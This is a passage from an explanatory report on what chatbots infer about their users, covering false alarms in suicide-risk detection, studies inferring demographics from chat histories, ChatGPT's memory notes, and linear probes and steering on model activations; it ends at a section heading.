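Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk of suicide, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

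- It flags 90% of the 1,500 people at risk, or 1,350, and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985.
- It therefore flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350, or 12%, are at risk.

The general formula for the share of flagged people who are at risk, which is the detector's precision, is:

precision = (sensitivity × share at risk) / (sensitivity × share at risk + (1 − specificity) × share not at risk)

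Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because precision would only reach 13%. Specificity makes most of the difference:

| Specificity | People wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 3% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% |

A specificity of 99% is hard to reach. The best program at eRisk 2025 had a long history to work with and still wrongly flagged about 29 of the 807 users without depression, a specificity of about 96%. The Ash model's specificity was 64%. Both looked for depression, but suicidal planning is much rarer, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct at the same specificities. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

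This detector flags 1.1% of users when only 0.15% are at risk, so a company that counted flags to estimate how common the problem is would overstate it more than sevenfold. Because the screening repeats every week, 41% of users who were never at risk would receive at least one false alarm in a year if false alarms fell at random. In practice they would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers and nurses, so fewer users would be affected, but those users would be flagged often.

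Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the system responds to a flagged conversation. A supportive message with a helpline number would reach 1,350 people who may need it and about 7.4 times as many who don't. It is worth sending if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the average annoyance to someone else. That seems likely for a short, tactful message, since most people can easily ignore it. A clumsy one could make users, including some of those at risk, feel watched and less willing to talk. Sending the conversation to another model for a closer check would burden the user even less.

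If a company instead called the police on the basis of the flag alone, officers would visit 11,335 people, 88% of whom would not be at risk. Each visit would expose a private conversation and could frighten or humiliate the person, and some could end violently. Even a visit to someone who is suicidal can do harm. If users came to expect such visits, those in most danger would have a strong reason to stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the detector's sensitivity would fall.

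A second check would help. If another detector with the same accuracy made independent mistakes, both would flag 1,215 people at risk and only about 100 others. But language models often make the same mistakes. For example, a suicide note written for a novel could fool both detectors. When Lin had raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 flag equal numbers of people, they disagreed with one another on 18% of the participants and with the questionnaire on 24%.

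A human reviewer can check for things the first detector wasn't designed to weigh, such as whether the person has a method, time and place in mind. Anthropic describes a similar review of cases that reach it through user reports or third parties, in which it assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. With the detector in this example, reviewers would read about eight flagged conversations for every person at risk they found, and they would never see the conversations of the 150 people it missed.

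## Real chat histories: what can be inferred from one conversation and from many

Most of what people type to a chatbot concerns a task, such as a cover letter, a recipe or a bug in code. Three studies from 2026 used real chatbot conversations, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a strong model could hardly tell who the user was from a single conversation. In another, an older model usually got users' country and gender right from months of their chats. The third examined the notes that ChatGPT keeps on its users and found that half of them recorded wishes, plans, feelings or beliefs.

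### One conversation

Neplenbroek and colleagues used two public collections of chats whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains 8,011 English conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants chose the subject freely in 3,113 of these, and in the rest they were asked to discuss something controversial or related to their values. The Community Alignment Dataset supplied another 26,521 English conversations, by 1,220 people in India and the United States. About three quarters of those began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

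The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, one PRISM conversation at a time and asked it to choose an option for each of seven attributes. They left out the Community Alignment chats because people reveal less about themselves when someone else has written their opening line. Kimi answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the others, most of which were about controversial subjects. These are the shares it got right:

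| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency (native speaker or not) | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Age (three groups) | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Education (three levels) | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. English proficiency is unusually easy to infer because non-native speakers often make recognisable mistakes. On education, Kimi did no better than random guessing among the three levels. It guessed too often that users were male, native speakers and under 35, and it never placed anyone in the oldest group, 55 and over.

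Kimi might have done better under other conditions. One prompt covered all seven attributes, and to save computing costs the researchers switched off the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons before it answers. But the conversations gave it very little to work with. The examples that Neplenbroek and colleagues print contain two user messages each. In one, somebody asks why racism still exists in the workplace and then how companies should deal with it. A careful human reader couldn't infer that person's age or marital status from that either.

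The researchers also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes generally did slightly better than chance in some of the later layers. For distinguishing between two equally common groups, such as native speakers and people who weren't fluent in English, their best F1 was about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for chance.

### The topic matters more than the group

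A model could still treat groups differently even if it can't identify them. To test this, Neplenbroek and colleagues added high-stakes questions to the end of the same conversations. They used 250 questions, 50 each on salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. One was what starting salary to request for a public relations job in Washington, and another was whether to see a doctor after several days of broken sleep. Llama, Gemma and a third open model, Qwen3.6 27B, answered them.

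Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. The recommended salary varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

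To explain that variation, the researchers fitted regressions on the users' demographics and on each conversation's topic, emotion, politeness, readability and vocabulary. Topic was generally the best predictor. For Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment chats, the regression accounted for 78% of the variation. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of tight budgets or job hunting. The organisers of that collection assigned the opening prompts at random, so Llama must have been responding to the topic itself, not using it as a proxy for who the user was.

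Some of the effects make little sense. Users who had been chatting about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal advice more favourable and Qwen's less favourable.

The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users. Gemma's salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,494 when two users belonged to the same demographic group and had discussed the same topic, $1,508 when only the group differed, and $1,678 when only the topic differed. A different topic therefore increased the gap about 13 times as much as a different group did ($184 compared with $14), but most of the gap was present even when users matched on both. PRISM's 22 topics are broad, so users who share one may still have had quite different conversations.

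When people choose their own topics, though, topic can be a proxy for demographics. Younger PRISM users talked more about job searches, and talking about job searches lowered the salary the models recommended. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the models then gave more liberal answers to political questions. A group can therefore get systematically different advice even if the model has inferred nothing about the group, and erasing the model's guess about a user's age wouldn't remove the difference.

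Topic seems to explain only part of the differences between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added it to the regressions, the influence of the demographic features fell by about 14%. The remaining influence could come from writing style, finer differences in subject matter, or some demographic inference.

### Months of conversations

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The participants exported their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country.

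Llama 3.3 70B first removed messages in which users identified themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two." It then read the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed each attribute. It did this 20 times per attribute, starting with the first 5% of each history and adding 5% each time.

| Attribute | F1, whole history | Accuracy, whole history | Accuracy, first 5% | Always the most common group (accuracy) |
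|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| Age (four groups) | 0.51 | 52% | 43% | 40% |

The result for country is impressive, since Llama could name any country and wasn't told that the sample came from only four. The F1 is higher than the accuracy because Llama could name countries outside those four. If it places a Nigerian in the United States, its recall for Nigeria falls, but its precision for the four countries doesn't.

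Zaman and Garimella conclude that the first 5% of a history already contains most of the signal for gender and country. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes the same donors and reports that the median user had sent 427 messages in 75 conversations. For that user, 5% is about 21 messages, or roughly four conversations. For the middle half of users, 5% ranges from about 8 to 60 messages. The filter then removed some of these messages.

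The conclusion holds for gender, because accuracy rose by only three points over the rest of the history, but it is too strong for country, since accuracy was 59% with 21 messages and 81% with the whole history. The researchers also report that the median user needed only 5% of their history for a stable, correct guess of country, but that median excludes users for whom the model never reached such a guess.

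Some changes in accuracy as the model was given more of the history can't be due to the evidence. Accuracy for age was 52% after 60% of the history, 43% after 65%, and 53% after 70%. A few more messages are unlikely to have made so many people harder to read, so the model's answers must have been unstable. Accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% after a quarter of the history to 81% at the end, although more messages should not make someone who writes in Portuguese harder to place.

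### Whom the model gets wrong

Llama classified only half of the 360 women correctly. It classified 165 (46%) as men and gave no usable answer for the rest. It classified only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. It did not correctly classify the age of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over, either putting them in a younger group or giving no valid answer.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. Llama inferred that users were male from technical subjects, in the West from technical skill, American from fluent English, and young from an interest in modern software. For example, it classified a user over 45 who asked about 3D modelling as younger.

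A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer, so the explanations are weak evidence by themselves. The gender and age errors are consistent with the explanations, but they could also come from the makeup of the sample. Two thirds of the sample were men and only 6% were 45 or over, so any program that favoured the more common groups would make more mistakes about the less common ones.

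The errors for country are better evidence of stereotyping, because nobody in the sample lived in the United States or Britain. Of Llama's 124 guesses outside the four countries where participants lived, 113 were one of those two. The paper's discussion overstates how often this happened. It reports that Llama took about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, but those shares include every wrong guess and amount to about 140 people, which is more than 113. Judging by its precision for India, Llama also wrongly placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India.

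Llama's guess of "woman" is much more informative than its guess of "man", though the two are about equally reliable in this sample. When it answered "woman", it was right 76% of the time, although only 34% of users were women. When it answered "man", it was right 79% of the time, but guessing "man" for every user would have been right 66% of the time. An advertiser could use these guesses to find half of the women. The other half, including many of those who ask about Linux or finance, would see advertisements meant for men.

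### Chats compared with searches and videos

Companies have profiled people from their web searches for two decades, so it is worth asking whether chats reveal anything more. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They ran the same test on each source and added several attributes. The scores are weighted F1:

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
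|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Vote in 2024 (three options) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

YouTube searches were best for inferring religion because people look up particular prayers and rituals there. Income was hard to infer from any source because well-off people search for ordinary things, and students look up expensive products and careers they don't yet have. Chats were best for inferring voting and education, perhaps because people explain more of their circumstances when asking for help than when typing a few words into a search box.

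With only 212 people, a gap of a few points between two sources could easily be chance. The results table also gives no majority baselines. If 80% of the participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India, a program that always answered "Hindu" would have a weighted F1 of 0.71, the same as the score from the ChatGPT chats. The sample's gender balance is known. Of the 212 users, 174 were men, so always answering "man" would score 0.74. Llama scored 0.88 for gender from the chats but correctly identified only 53% of the women.

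### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT also saves notes about its users during normal use, through its memory feature. In an audit presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of these notes. Of the 80 participants, 65 had at least one saved note. In the conversations that produced notes, ChatGPT saved about one for every 11 messages.

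The psychological content in 52% of the notes is usually less intimate than it sounds, because the category includes preferences and goals. Of these notes, 73% contained a preference or goal, and only 14% contained an emotion, or about 7% of all the notes. ChatGPT mostly recorded what people wanted to do, which is useful to both an assistant and an advertiser.

About 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and about a third of participants had notes that included health information, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators on only 74% of a sample.

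Most of the notes repeat what the user said rather than infer something new. The finding that 84% rested directly on the user's own words came from matching the words in each note against the user's history, and a long history contains most common words anyway. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but isn't quite what they said.

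Larger audits of the donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan also found that users rarely ask for these notes. Zaman and Hoque found that users had explicitly requested 4.6% of 7,051 notes. They also found that ChatGPT recorded temporary states as something like lasting traits. In one example, whose details they altered for privacy, it recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. Someone who asks about a cough in February probably doesn't want advice in July that assumes the cough is chronic.

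In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella took a quick first look at 12,112 notes, using GPT-5 to label them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. But harmless notes can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a person from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and whose wife, Maria, is pregnant with their second child. More than a quarter of the users also had notes that identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues, who had no way of knowing this.

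OpenAI has since changed how memory works. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original system of April 2024 wrote notes during a conversation. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats. In June 2026 it began introducing a new system, built on that process, which combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date. The new system is meant to revise facts as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If this works, it should also stop old coughs from being treated as current.

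Users can read and correct a summary of this picture, or switch back to the list of notes where that option is available. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary can leave out details, and that ChatGPT may also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Outside researchers can no longer measure what ChatGPT remembers just by counting the entries in a list. ChatGPT now has access to information much closer to the long histories that Zaman and Garimella studied than to a single PRISM conversation.

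### Why the results seem to clash

The two studies of inference disagree less once their scores are on the same scale. In the four-country sample, always answering "man" would misclassify 34% of users, while Llama misclassified 24% after reading everything. It therefore avoided 10 of every 34 errors, or 30%. The same calculation for the other results gives the following shares:

| Attribute | One PRISM conversation (Kimi) | First 5% of a ChatGPT history (Llama) | Whole history (Llama) |
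|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 18% | 20% | 30% |
| Age | −5% | 6% | 20% |
| Country | – | 27% | 67% |

For gender, one conversation and the first 21 or so messages of a history gave almost the same improvement over the baseline. The whole history gave a larger improvement but still left 70% of the baseline's errors. The comparison is rough because the models, participants and age groups all differed. Kimi is newer and stronger than Llama, so model ability probably doesn't explain the worse results from single conversations. Llama may have benefited from writing out its reasoning, which Zaman and Garimella found improved its accuracy.

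Most of the apparent conflict comes from country, which was Llama's best result and which Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't have Kimi predict. Country is also easier to recognise than marital status or religion. A Brazilian who writes in Portuguese nearly reveals their country, and the filter for self-disclosures didn't remove that clue. The PRISM conversations were all in English, so they gave Kimi no similar clue.

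In real use, long histories also help because people eventually say who they are. Zaman and Garimella deliberately removed this advantage from their test. Their classifier found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million original messages, using a very broad definition that included jobs, habits and moods. Only 1.5% of those flagged messages were mainly about the user's age, but that still averages about five per donor. A chatbot that keeps everything often doesn't need to infer a user's age, because the user has already mentioned it.

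Where the user hasn't, a longer history corrects some of the model's mistakes but leaves many in place. When Llama had the whole history instead of a quarter of it, its accuracy rose from 41% to 53% for Pakistanis and from 46% to 50% for women, and stayed just under 90% for men. It recognised none of the users aged 45 or over with either amount. More text doesn't help if the model misreads it. For example, if a model associates Linux with men, each question a woman asks about Linux gives it more evidence for the wrong answer.

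## Linear probes: reading user attributes from a model's activations

Asking a model about a user shows what it can infer on request. Researchers can also use a linear probe to look for this information in the model's activations, without asking the model. This requires access to the activations, so outside researchers mostly probe openly downloadable models.

### How to build a probe

Building a probe for the user's gender takes four steps:

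1. Collect conversations and label each one with the user's gender.
2. Run each conversation through the model and save the activations at one layer and one position in the text.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the saved numbers.
4. Test the classifier on conversations left out of the fitting.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

P(woman) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

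Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The probe adds b to the weighted sum of the activations (w · x), and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose a model has three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, with b at zero. The total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is 0.83, so the probe gives an 83% probability that the user is a woman. Researchers fit the probe by adjusting w and b until it gives high probabilities to the correct labels. For an attribute with several groups, such as age, they fit one set of weights per group.

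The last step matters because a probe can easily fit its training data by chance. One model discussed below has 5,120 activations at each layer and position, and its gender probe was trained on 1,920 conversations. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The position at which activations are recorded affects what the result means. Some researchers add a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the conversation and record the activations at its last word. This makes the attribute easier to read, but the model may compute the user's gender only because the added sentence prompts it to. Recording at the end of the user's message avoids this.

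### The TalkTuner dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their system, TalkTuner, displayed the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. It ran on Llama-2-Chat 13B, which Meta had released for download.

The team couldn't find suitable real conversations with these labels, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 synthetic ones. Each prompt specified an attribute of the invented user, and the gender prompt included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The team then had GPT-4 classify the conversations, and its answers matched the assigned label 93% of the time for gender, 95% for socioeconomic status and 88% for age. It usually couldn't classify education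 unless the user had stated it.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. The "reading" probes used an added sentence of the kind described above and correctly classified 94% to 98% of the held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. The "control" probes used the end of the user's last message and correctly classified 91% to 96%.

The team then tested whether they could change the chatbot's answers by steering. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. While the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to its activations in layers 20 to 29:

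new activations = activations + N × w

They did this twice per question, pushing towards opposite groups, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which group. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 117 of the 120 questions (97.5%) with the control probes, and for 80% to 93% with the reading probes, depending on the attribute. Guessing would give 50%. Some effects were unwelcome. For example, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

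### Nineteen people see their profiles

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a party. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard added, and one with a dashboard they could correct. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, and its accuracy surprised several participants.

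That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a degree, 11 were women, and 17 were aged 18 to 34. The dashboard's "adult" category ran from 18 to 64, so if the two older participants were also under 65, labelling everyone a college-educated adult woman would have got 86% of the age, gender and education labels right.

Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but the group was so small that a few people could account for the gap.

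When the dashboard was wrong about a user, its reading sometimes still seemed to explain the chatbot's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had misidentified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of match several times.

Participants also found biases by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers with gender set to male than with it set to female. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy, but most wanted the display anyway (average rating 6.1 out of 7). One said that if the profile was always there, she would rather see and adjust it.

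### Counting words works almost as well

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, objected to taking the probes' high accuracy as evidence that Llama held a model of its user, because a much simpler program can score about the same on these conversations. That program, a classifier, used only the words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in each conversation, with no access to Llama and no other knowledge of English.

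Garg proposes judging a probe against two reference scores. The floor is the score that simple inputs, such as word counts, already give. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe offers evidence of something beyond the simple inputs only if it recovers some of it:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

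For the TalkTuner conversations, the scores were as follows:

| Attribute | Always the most common group | Word and letter counts (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the highest possible ceiling is 1, so the headroom is 0.08. The reading probe scores 0.02 above the floor, so the share of headroom recovered is 0.02 / 0.08, or 25% (Garg gets 27% from unrounded scores). But 0.02 is only about ten of the 480 test conversations. The 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the true share could be anywhere from nothing to about 45%. With so little headroom, the share means little, and it is safer to say the probe and the word counter did about equally well.

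Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. I don't think this does much to answer this kind of objection, even partly. Each conversation in the reading test ended with the same added sentence, so at the input its last word carries no information about the user. Later layers add information from earlier words, and accuracy would rise in the same way if that information were only a rough count of telltale words.

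The invented users' messages contain the words that reveal their attributes. When Garg gave the classifier only those messages, it still scored 0.91 to 0.98. It recovered the age labels better than GPT-4 had (98% against 88%), presumably because it had learned how GPT-3.5 and Llama write a "child" or an "adolescent" and GPT-4 had not.

A further test supports this for some attributes. When trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, the classifier scored 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 when trained on Llama's own conversations. For gender, the two scores were almost the same (0.76 and 0.77), so the cues were not peculiar to one model's writing. Llama's conversations seem to have contained fewer of them.

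These accuracies can't establish that Llama has a user model, because the instructions put the attribute into the conversations' wording. Garg stresses that this doesn't show Llama lacks one. A better test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Real chats come closer, and on the PRISM chats discussed earlier, probes were only modestly better than chance.

A probe can pass this kind of check. Garg also re-examined probes that predict whether a statement is true. Other researchers had trained them on comparisons between numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish to English. The probes scored 97%, while a word counter trained in the same way scored 49%, about chance, because learning which number words appear in true statements doesn't help it judge translations.

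### What the steering results still support

Adding the control probes' weights to Llama's activations changed its answers, nearly always as expected, so those directions can affect what it writes. Word counts can't do this, though they can predict a label. The control probes steered better than the reading probes even though they were less accurate and all scored below the word-count floor. A probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much its direction affects the answers. Garg's method doesn't test such effects and isn't meant to.

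The steering results don't show whether Llama uses these directions when it isn't being steered. The researchers chose a steering strength that worked on a few trial questions, and it may exceed anything that occurs in normal use. The direction for "woman" might also represent femininity in general rather than the user's gender, in which case steering would make Llama mention women's hairstyles whoever the user was. Because GPT-4 compared answers in pairs, a slight but consistent difference would count as a success.

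The case of the man who was offered dresses is better evidence of normal use, since nobody was steering the chatbot. But if the chatbot happened to suggest a dress in its first reply, the probe could have picked up the word "dress" from that reply.

### Stereotypes against stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already criticised the TalkTuner data because the models that wrote the conversations conveyed users' attributes largely through stereotypes. This made it impossible to tell how much a probe had learned from stereotypes and how much from other cues. To separate the two, they trained their probes only on opening messages that either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information, and they included "no information" as a possible answer.

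The tests came after the opening message, when the simulated user asked for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup. The researchers built 14,000 such conversations from templates and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

When users stated nothing about themselves, stereotypical topics had a large effect on some models. The probe for Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian after stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the share rose from 0% to 24.6%.

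Asking the models directly would not have revealed this. When the user asked "What is my race?" or the equivalent for another attribute, at most 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. But when one of these users asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Some stereotypes outweighed what users had said about themselves. This happened with Gemma when users introduced themselves as white or non-binary, or when stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests clashed with their introduction. In these cases, the probe predicted the group suggested by their interests in 56% to 74% of conversations and the group they had stated in only 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted stated identities much more reliably, but still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. When topics clashed with the user's stated gender, Gemma's answers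 to questions such as requests for advice also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

The probes may be less reliable late in a conversation than they were on the introductions. Even after neutral topics, the probes for Gemma and Llama tended to classify users as children, although nothing in the conversations suggested they were. A probe may also respond to the topic of Japanese food when the model has inferred nothing about the user. To partly guard against these problems, Neplenbroek and colleagues checked which group the model would name after "I think the race of this user is", which requires no trained probe. This check also showed strong effects of stereotypes.

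Steering could restore an identity that the user had stated, making the correct group the model's most likely next word in more than 77% of conversations despite the clashing topics. Steering towards "no information" worked less well and often made the models mention the stereotyped group more.

### Names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar approach with four models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their training messages stated the user's gender, race and wealth, and also mentioned someone who differed from the user, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." This kept the probe from relying only on whether the word "rich" appeared, although a program that counted pairs of words could still detect "I'm poor".

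The more informative test used messages that mentioned only a name or a job. For Magistral, the largest model, probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames more common among Black Americans from those more common among white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. Across 50 occupations, the probes' gender readings rose with the actual share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 for Magistral, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.87 for Qwen3. The wealth readings tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

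The TalkTuner probes did not have to show this kind of transfer. A word counter trained on statements like "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from "I'm a plumber", so the link between plumbers and men must come from the model. However, the probes are matching population averages here, so they will probably classify a male nurse who mentions his job as a woman. The more closely a probe reflects the workforce, the more consistently it will make this error.

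The results also don't show whether the model infers something about the user or merely associates the word "nurse" with women. Two further tests favour the first explanation, that the model makes an inference about the user. The probes still worked on messages that also described someone else, such as one from a pregnant user about a poor Black man giving up his seat. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shifted the models' activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from changed between France and Nigeria.

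### Personality and politics

Probes for personality have been less successful. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe for each Big Five trait on Llama 3.2 3B, using about 100 synthetic dialogues for each end of the trait. They then tested the probes on conversations in which one real person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. No method was best overall. The probes were slightly better than prompting at predicting the listener's extraversion, but worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness.

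Part of the trouble may lie in how the team turned the probes' output into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × P(trait)

P is the probe's estimate of the probability that someone is, say, extraverted, not of how extraverted they are. If P is 95%, the formula gives a score of 4.8, even for someone who is only a little more outgoing than average.

The scores also changed too quickly to reflect lasting traits. One listener's neuroticism score fell to the minimum when they agreed to donate, and their agreeableness score dropped sharply when they asked a clarifying question. The probes seem to have picked up how cooperative each message sounded, which is a temporary state, though it might still be useful to a persuader.

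Probes for politics gave a clearer result, though on easier material. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B single tweets by members of the US Congress, asked it to identify the author's party, and trained a probe at every layer. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.89 between layers 5 and 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and was about 0.935 at layer 18. But politicians tweet about politics in their party's vocabulary, which a classifier that only counts words could also learn. The model had also been asked about party, so the result doesn't show that it would infer a user's politics during an unrelated task, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

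### Whose emotion is it?

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained two-layer probes, which can learn more complicated patterns than linear ones, to sort Reddit-style messages into six emotions or neutral. For the smallest model they tested, Qwen3 0.6B, the probe was right 72% of the time, compared with 51% for asking the model. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 81% and 79%, so asking the larger model evidently recovered most of what the probe could find.

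The probes' accuracy was at chance at the input and highest in the middle or later layers. The probes could also detect the user's emotion from activations hundreds of tokens into the reply, and anger and fear remained detectable longest. Replies to angry people are often soothing throughout, so the probes may have been detecting anger from the reply's tone, which wouldn't require the model to keep track of the user's mood.

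The labels are another weakness. A larger Qwen model assigned them, and it had also rewritten many neutral posts to add emotion. One printed example of "sadness" reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

A chatbot's activations may represent the emotion in the user's message, the emotion suited to the reply, or both. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic separated these in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave one direction per emotion without fitting a classifier.

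They then wrote eight messages in which the user's mood didn't suit the reply, such as one from somebody sure that weeks of chest pain were nothing to worry about. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before Claude's reply. The later readings predicted the reply's emotional tone well, with a correlation of 0.87. A dashboard using these later readings would mostly show the user the tone of the upcoming reply.

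Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for directions specific to the user, using dialogues in which they varied the emotions of the human and the AI separately, but found none. Claude had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party's. Both sets worked in much the same way when the human and the AI swapped places, or when both speakers were people. A probe that follows a user's emotion through a chat would therefore have to switch directions whenever the speaker changed.

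Even when taken on the user's own words, the readings don't always describe the user's feelings. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers. Almost all the wording was identical, so Claude must have used what it had learned about the drug. The reading reflected the danger the user was in rather than their cheerful mood, and knowing about the danger is arguably more useful to a chatbot.

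The team also looked for a lasting record of how each speaker felt. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with 7% expected by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings contained little clear emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may not keep a lasting record and may instead draw on the earlier text when a speaker's emotion becomes relevant. A probe at any one position could then miss an emotion that still affects a later reply.

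## Reading what the model believes about its user

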